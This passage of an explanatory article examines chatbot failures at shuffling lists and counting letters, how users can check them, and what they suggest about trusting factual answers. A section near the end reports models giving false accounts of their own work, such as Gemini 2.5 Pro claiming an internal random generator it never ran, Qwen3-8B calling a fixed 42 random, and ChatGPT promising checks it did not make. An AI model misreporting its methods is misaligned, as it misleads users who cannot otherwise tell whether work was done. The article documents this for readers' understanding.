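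These studies did not test shuffling or letter counting, so they don't show how often a chatbot runs code for such requests. It is safest to ask the chatbot explicitly to run code, for example with "Use Python to shuffle the numbers 1 to 50 and show me the code and its output".

### Checking a list of fifty

Anyone can check a shuffled list of 1 to 50 without knowing how the chatbot made it:

1. Count the entries. There should be 50.
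2. Remove duplicates and count again. If the number drops, the list has repeats.
3. Compare what remains with the full set from 1 to 50. This shows which numbers are missing and which do not belong.

Suppose a reply has 50 entries, but only 49 remain after removing duplicates. Comparing these with the required numbers shows that 4 and 38 are missing and that 51 does not belong. A length check alone would miss these errors because the repeated number and 51 replaced the two missing numbers.

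If the list is stored under the name `x`, Python can do the whole check at once:

```python
len(x) == 50 and set(x) == set(range(1, 51))
```

A spreadsheet works too. After sorting the list in ascending order, row 1 should contain 1, row 2 should contain 2, and so on. At the first row that doesn't match, a number that is too low means a repeat, and one that is too high means an omission. (An entry below 1 shows up in the first row.)

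### Asking the chatbot to check

It is tempting to ask the chatbot whether its list is complete. How well this works depends heavily on the model.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its parts removed, and asked what was missing. Some of the texts were sequences of numbers in ascending, descending or random order, which makes the task close to checking a shuffled list. These are some of the F1 scores for number sequences, as percentages:

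| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 48.1 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.7 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 29.5 |

Reasoning helped both models that were tested with and without it. Across all kinds of text, it added about 8,000 tokens per question, roughly three times the length of the average document.

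The models spotted additions much more easily than omissions. When the researchers inserted foreign lines into poems instead of removing lines, the three models tested scored nearly 99.5%. The researchers suggest that attention has difficulty with gaps because a missing line leaves no token to attend to. Putting a visible marker at each gap supports this explanation, as it raised scores by 35.7% on average. But markers are no use as a remedy, because anyone who can place them already knows where the gaps are.

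The models also did worse when fewer items were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. A list of fifty numbers with one omitted is missing only 2% of them, so it may be harder to check than the lists in the main test.

These models are from 2025 or earlier. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) reran the test with the somewhat newer Claude 4 Sonnet, which found about 93% of the missing items under one set of prompts. That figure does not account for false alarms.

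Checking an answer also doesn't guarantee a better one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, models proposed candidates for an answer key and then verified them, but the resulting keys were no better than those written in a single attempt.

To find what is missing, it helps to check whether each expected item is present. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, argues for this approach to finding omissions in medical records, where a list of expected items gives the checker something to look for. For a shuffled list, a user could have the chatbot go through the numbers from 1 to 50 and mark each one it finds. The chatbot can still make mistakes doing this, unlike the one-line program above.

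### Testing whether the shuffle is fair

A list that passes every check may still be the same one the chatbot gives everybody, so testing for fairness requires many lists. For example, three items have six possible orders, so in 600 separate calls a fair shuffler should give each order about 100 times.

Some variation is normal, and the chi-square test measures whether there is too much of it. For each order, the tester takes the difference between the actual count and the expected one, squares it, and divides by the expected count. Adding up the six results gives

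χ² = sum of (actual − expected)² / expected

With six possible orders, a fair shuffler stays below 11.07 in 95% of such tests. A higher value therefore rejects uniformity at the 5% level. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Order | Chatbot 1 | Chatbot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 112 | 130 |
| A, C, B | 94 | 70 |
| B, A, C | 103 | 125 |
| B, C, A | 88 | 75 |
| C, A, B | 107 | 120 |
| C, B, A | 96 | 80 |
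| χ² | 3.98 | 38.5 |

The first chatbot passes and the second clearly fails. The second would have passed a test of the first item alone, because A, B and C each come first 200 times. But it puts the last two items in alphabetical order too often.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If a chatbot gave one order 20% of the time and each of the others 16%, a test with 600 calls would miss the bias more often than not. More calls would make it easier to detect. For longer lists, testers can apply the same formula to simpler counts, such as how often each number comes first or follows 7.

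## What these failures say about trusting factual answers

Anyone can check a shuffled list or count the letters in a word. Factual answers are harder to check, because people usually ask for facts they don't know. Many users therefore treat the simple failures as a warning, and doubt what a chatbot writes about history or medicine if it can't put fifty numbers in random order or count the r's in "strawberry".

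### The case for distrust

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in Communications of the ACM that it could not reliably count to four and that it made things up. They considered both kinds of error inevitable in a system trained to produce one plausible-sounding word after another.

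In *ChatGPT in Shambles* (February 2025), Marcus described a ten-minute test of the free version of ChatGPT. He asked for a table of income and population in the United States, and noticed only later that more than half the states were missing. When he pointed this out, ChatGPT apologised and wrote a longer list that left out Alaska. He then asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canada's provinces. The counts looked wrong, so he told it to double-check. It then counted the "h" in "Northwest" as a vowel and gave "British Columbia" nine vowels instead of six. Marcus complained that ChatGPT's corrections were wrong and that it had expressed no uncertainty until he challenged it.

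The linguist Mark Liberman reported a similar case in December 2024, in Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"*. He asked GPT-4o how many times "e" occurs in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. It went through the sentence word by word, but skipped some words and miscounted others, giving "becomes" three e's and "dissolve" two. It gave a total of 56, though its own counts added up to 55 and the right answer is 50. When Liberman asked again, it gave the right total and a short program that worked. He concluded that people should be careful about relying on ChatGPT for even the simplest data analysis. In the comments, he added that such systems are not generally reliable outside the cases their developers have trained and tested them on.

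These are single conversations with old models, so they can't show how often such errors occur. The best argument for distrust is that a chatbot's confidence is no sign that it has checked its answer. ChatGPT gave Marcus its wrong vowel counts as confidently as its right ones. This argument doesn't depend on how common the errors are or whether they share a cause.

Suppose a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 factual questions right and sounds confident in 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. It then gives 76 confident right answers and 19 confident wrong ones. A confident answer is right 80% of the time, the same as its answers overall, so the tone doesn't help a reader judge which ones are right. If it sounded confident in only five of its wrong answers, a confident answer would be right 94% of the time.

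This argument removes one reason for believing the chatbot's facts, so the reader has to find another. It doesn't show that the facts are wrong, and most of those in the example are right.

A chatbot's tone could be a better guide to its accuracy than it is now. In *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability*, Ashbach (2025) quotes the researcher Mark Steyvers as saying that people can better tell right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflects the model's confidence. But asking a model to state its confidence may not be enough. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a test of short factual questions in which every model's stated confidence was higher than its accuracy.

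### Why one failure may not predict another

The main reply to Marcus and Liberman is that recalling a fact, drawing at random and reading letters require different things of a model. To name the capital of France, a model should put nearly all its probability on one answer, which its training text repeats constantly. To simulate a fair coin flip, it must split its probability evenly between heads and tails. A model that concentrates its probability on one answer can therefore be very good at naming capitals even if it is very bad at simulating coin flips. Reading letters is a separate difficulty because models process text as tokens, which hide the individual letters.

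Liberman gave an example in August 2025, in Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?*. He asked GPT-5 for a map of the United States with each state named, and the map labelled North Dakota "MOROTA" and Florida "FEORDA". But when he asked for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas, the list was perfect. The fault lay in drawing the words, so the map was a poor guide to GPT-5's knowledge of geography.

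Current models show the same contrast on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The earlier Claude Fable 5 lost count of a row of identical letters after a little over 300, although a patient child could count them. The exam score measures more than recall, because the exam also tests reasoning and the model could use tools.

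Dai and Fan's comparison across models also supports the reply, because counting capacity was only weakly related to scores on the same exam.

No study seems to have tested the same models on shuffling, letter-counting and factual questions to see whether failure at one predicts failure at another. Hu and colleagues call for a benchmark covering random draws, factual confidence, variety and self-assessment together. Such a study would also have to account for general ability, as Dai and Fan did.

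The reply also limits what a chatbot's successes can prove. If a miscounted word is little evidence of how well a chatbot knows chemistry, neither is a correct chemistry answer much evidence that it knows the opening hours of a local museum.

### How people judge a model by its mistakes

Models don't acquire abilities in the same order as people, so a chatbot that can't count the letters in a word may still be able to answer graduate questions in chemistry. A person who can't count them is unlikely to know much chemistry, because someone who can answer graduate questions can almost certainly count letters.

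Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. They asked survey respondents how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents did not change their estimate.

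When people changed their estimates, mistakes had more influence than successes. The researchers trained a small language model on the survey to predict when people would change their estimate. For random pairs of questions, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. It also predicted that a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would affect people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, while a right answer would make little difference. A failure like "strawberry" therefore probably harms a chatbot's reputation more than a correct count would help it.

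Generalising from one chatbot answer to another often goes wrong. Llama 2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It tracked the positions of players in one football problem, then failed on another with almost the same wording. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, participants predicted quite well whether a person who got one question right would get a related one right, but did much worse with language models.

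Vafa and colleagues also calculated what such misjudgements cost. They scored people's predicted beliefs with

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α sets how much wrong answers matter. An α of 99 represents a cautious user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure. After rescaling so that 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.569 when right and wrong answers counted equally, the best of eight models. For the most cautious user it scored 0.379, the worst of the eight, because people had become too confident about questions it then got wrong. However, the best model at that setting scored only 0.013 higher, and the beliefs came from the prediction model rather than from people who had used GPT-4.

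Other studies confirm that people carry an impression from one task to the next. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI whose accuracy differed across three tasks: grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as fast as the evidence justified.

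It is less clear that people lose more trust in a tool when it fails at easy tasks than when it fails at hard ones. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that people distrust detection systems that fail on images that look easy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same with a tool that draws diagrams. They showed 577 people ten attempts with one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which earned them 50 cents if it succeeded.

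More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But people who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns of error were easy to notice, so participants could tell what the tool was good for. They compare it to a calculator, which people trust because they know what it can do, even though it is nothing like a person. It is harder to tell where a chatbot will fail. People also tend to assume that a chatbot resembles them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices.

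### One fault or several

The simple failures would be more informative about facts if they had the same cause as false statements. Hu and colleagues come closest to arguing this, in a paper from November 2026. They treat a wide range of failures as *miscalibration*, a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality, and they distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | What fails to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
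| Probabilistic | The model's draws and the requested probabilities | Answering 7 too often when asked for a random number |
| Semantic | Confidence and correctness | Stating that "strawberry" has two r's |
| Distributional | The model's range of answers and the range of good ones | Stories full of the same clichés |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its ability and its real ability | Skipping a tool that it needs |

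Hallucination, in which a model presents a false or unsupported statement as true, can be seen as the same kind of failure as the strawberry error, because in both cases the model gives a wrong answer with too much confidence.

Hu and colleagues call their framework "diagnostic rather than causal", and they don't claim that miscalibration is the only root of these failures. They discuss the objection that the four kinds of failure are separate problems with separate solutions, such as looking facts up or training for variety. They reply that such solutions are patches, because the model still can't represent its own uncertainty, and that lasting progress requires "targeting this root". That is a causal claim, which a diagnostic framework can't support, because two faults can fit the same description and have different origins.

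Gu and colleagues treat the first two kinds as different problems. Most research on calibration measures whether a model's confidence in an answer matches how often it is right. Gu and colleagues instead test whether repeated answers follow a distribution that the prompt specifies. A fair coin flip, for example, has no correct answer for the model to be confident about.

The effects of post-training offer some support for a shared cause. Base models make fairer random draws than the chatbots built from them. The base version of GPT-4 was also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse. Letter counting doesn't fit this pattern, because small base models were already near chance at it. Post-training has also reduced some false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

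The failures also probably have several causes, since different remedies work for different tasks. Written reasoning helps with letter tasks but not with coin flips. Putting a random number in the prompt helps with coin flips, but it can't supply a missing fact.

### A miscounted letter and an unknown birthday

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains more precisely where letter-counting and factual errors differ. The team, mostly from OpenAI, gave models two similar requests. The first asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told the model to give just the number if it knew. The word has one D, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The second asked for Kalai's birthday, again only if the model knew it. His birthday is in autumn, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts: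 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

Kalai and colleagues class the miscount as a *poor model* error because the answer follows a rule that a better model can learn to apply. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably found one D. The researchers suggest that R1 had similar training data, so the difference comes from how well each model handles the task.

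A birthday is an *arbitrary fact*, which follows no rule, so a model can't work it out by reasoning if the training text doesn't contain it. For anyone who wants to judge a chatbot's factual answers by how well it counts letters, this is the most important difference between the two tasks. A model can improve at either one without improving at the other.

The paper also proves that a model that learns to imitate text will make some false statements, even if every sentence in its training text is true. The proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones of the kind found in the training text and half are random false ones. A model can take the quiz by marking as true any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that

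share of false statements written ≥ 2 × (share of quiz mistakes) − (true options / false options) − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of its training text, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. The middle term is also small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right date. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it gets about half the quiz wrong. Doubling that gives an error rate close to 100% on the birthdays it states.

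For arbitrary facts, the researchers turn this into a rough forecast. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The forecast is based on a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the number of things that appear only once in a sample to estimate how many others the sample missed. A model can't learn birthdays that are missing from its training text.

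This argument challenges Marcus and Davis's explanation because it applies to any model that learns to match the patterns of text, whether or not it writes one word at a time. Under this argument, false statements are also not inevitable in a finished chatbot, because a program that used a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never make one.

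Letters and birthdays do have something in common here. Both requests allowed the model not to answer, and it guessed both times.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame this habit partly on how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular tests the team examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On a test scored this way, a model that is 30% sure earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so guessing is the better policy however unsure the model is. Developers who adjust their models to score well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

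Humanity's Last Exam is one of the nine, so Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% doesn't show how many of the remaining questions the model got wrong and how many it declined to answer.

The researchers propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should decline, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average and should answer.

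This theoretical argument about incentives explains why a model guesses instead of declining to answer, but not why it lacks the right answer. It therefore explains the confidence in a wrong letter count better than it explains the miscount itself.

### How often models guess

Direct tests of factual answers are a much better guide to factual reliability than tasks with lists or letters. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one, AA-Omniscience, with difficult questions from many technical fields. Artificial Analysis (2025) justifies the test with the same argument as Kalai and colleagues, that tests with no penalty for wrong answers encourage models to attempt every question. A wrong answer lowers a model's score as much as a right one raises it, and declining has no effect, so guessing improves the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

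The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it didn't answer correctly. These are the rates for four current models. The first comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the others from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026):

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
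| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* explains that the rate in the table is the proportion of wrong answers among all attempts that weren't correct, including refusals. It leaves out every question the model got right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong.

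The older Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, yet *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* puts its accuracy at 54%. Out of 100 questions, it got 54 right, answered about 40 wrongly and declined about six. The 88% is the share of wrong answers among the 46 questions it didn't get right. Among all questions, the share was about 40%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much, either. A model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis's current results page, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on that page, 79%, so even if it guessed whenever it didn't know, it would answer only 21% of the questions incorrectly. A model with 30% accuracy and a 40% hallucination rate would answer 28% incorrectly.

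A reader therefore needs both numbers. Accuracy shows the extent of a model's knowledge of the tested subject, and the hallucination rate shows how it responds when it lacks the answer.

How often a model guesses also depends on its effort setting. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 11% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 4% at medium effort. Other tests also give very different figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. These rates come from a different measure and an earlier version of the model, so they don't contradict the 59%.

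The range from 4% to 59% suggests that a system that learns by predicting text doesn't have to guess. All four models were trained that way, so the difference probably comes from their developers' later choices. How well a model counts letters doesn't predict any of these rates.

### Accounts of work that never happened

Chatbots also make false statements about their own methods. For example, a chatbot asked for a random number may give a made-up explanation of how it chose the number.

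The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Pro's claim that its internal generator had produced a 3. Earlier in the same reasoning, it had considered code that would generate a random number and written "Let's pretend the random number is 7". After the claim, it formatted 3 as its result and wrote that the task was done, but then answered 8.

Gu and colleagues give several more examples. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it had rolled a ten-sided die "internally" and got a 1, but it answered 4. In another, it reported getting a 7 from its supposed generator and then a 1 on a second try. It picked the 7, which would not be a fair draw even if the generator existed. Qwen3-8B, which always answered 42 when its reasoning was off, added a note to one of those answers saying that the number was randomly generated.

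Some chatbot explanations contain real calculations but still mislead. When asked for a random letter, Qwen3-14B started with 1234, squared it to get 1,522,756, took four digits from the result and converted them to the letter "m". The multiplication is correct, but 1234 is not a random starting number, and the same steps will always turn it into "m".

The Gemini texts are summaries of the model's reasoning and may not reproduce it exactly, which could explain some of the mismatched numbers but not the claim to have used a generator. The model most likely made that claim because it learned from text in which people describe running random number generators, and such a description naturally follows a request for a random number.

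A chatbot can also write "I have checked the source" or "I verified each entry" without having checked anything. In Marcus's test, a promise to check didn't show whether the correction would be right. ChatGPT promised to verify its table of states and then restored Alaska, but when he told it to double-check the vowels, its new counts were still wrong.

A record made by other software is better evidence. If the chatbot's interface displays the program it ran and the output, or a working link to the page it cites, the user can compare them with the answer. A working link only shows that the page exists, so the user still has to check whether the page supports the claim.

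### What each failure says about a fact

Of these simple failures, omissions from lists are the most relevant to trusting factual answers, because many factual answers are lists. Even if every population in Marcus's first table had been right, the table would have been useless for finding the largest state because it left states out. A user who has seen a chatbot skip numbers in a shuffle has reason to check whether a list of countries or side effects is complete, even if each entry is correct.

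Miscounting is a reason to doubt totals that the chatbot has to work out for the reply, such as how many of the countries it has just listed are in Africa. It is a much weaker reason to doubt totals stated explicitly in its training text. A model can correctly state that the United States has 50 states and still fail to list 50 of them, as ChatGPT did.

When a chatbot miscounts letters, that is weak evidence that it will get a date or a chemical reaction wrong. The mistake matters more when the answer must be correct to the character, as with a serial number or a web address, because one wrong character makes the answer useless.

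A chatbot's biased random choices are almost no evidence about whether it can correctly name the capital of France. They matter more when a user asks for an example or repeats a question to check the answer. A chatbot asked for a typical novel or a typical patient may give nearly everyone the same one. Getting the same answer ten times is also weaker evidence than ten independent witnesses agreeing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times it was asked for a random number, which shows that a model can be consistent even when no fact supports its answer.

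DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. They couldn't all be right, so even someone who didn't know the date could have told that the model was guessing. Asking again in a new conversation is therefore an easy way to expose some guesses, although getting the same answer again doesn't confirm it.

An invented fact is the best warning that a chatbot's other facts may be wrong, mainly those similar to it. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because their training text repeats it so often, but a little-known scientist's birthday may appear there once or not at all. A reader who catches a chatbot making up one obscure date should look up the other obscure dates in the same reply.
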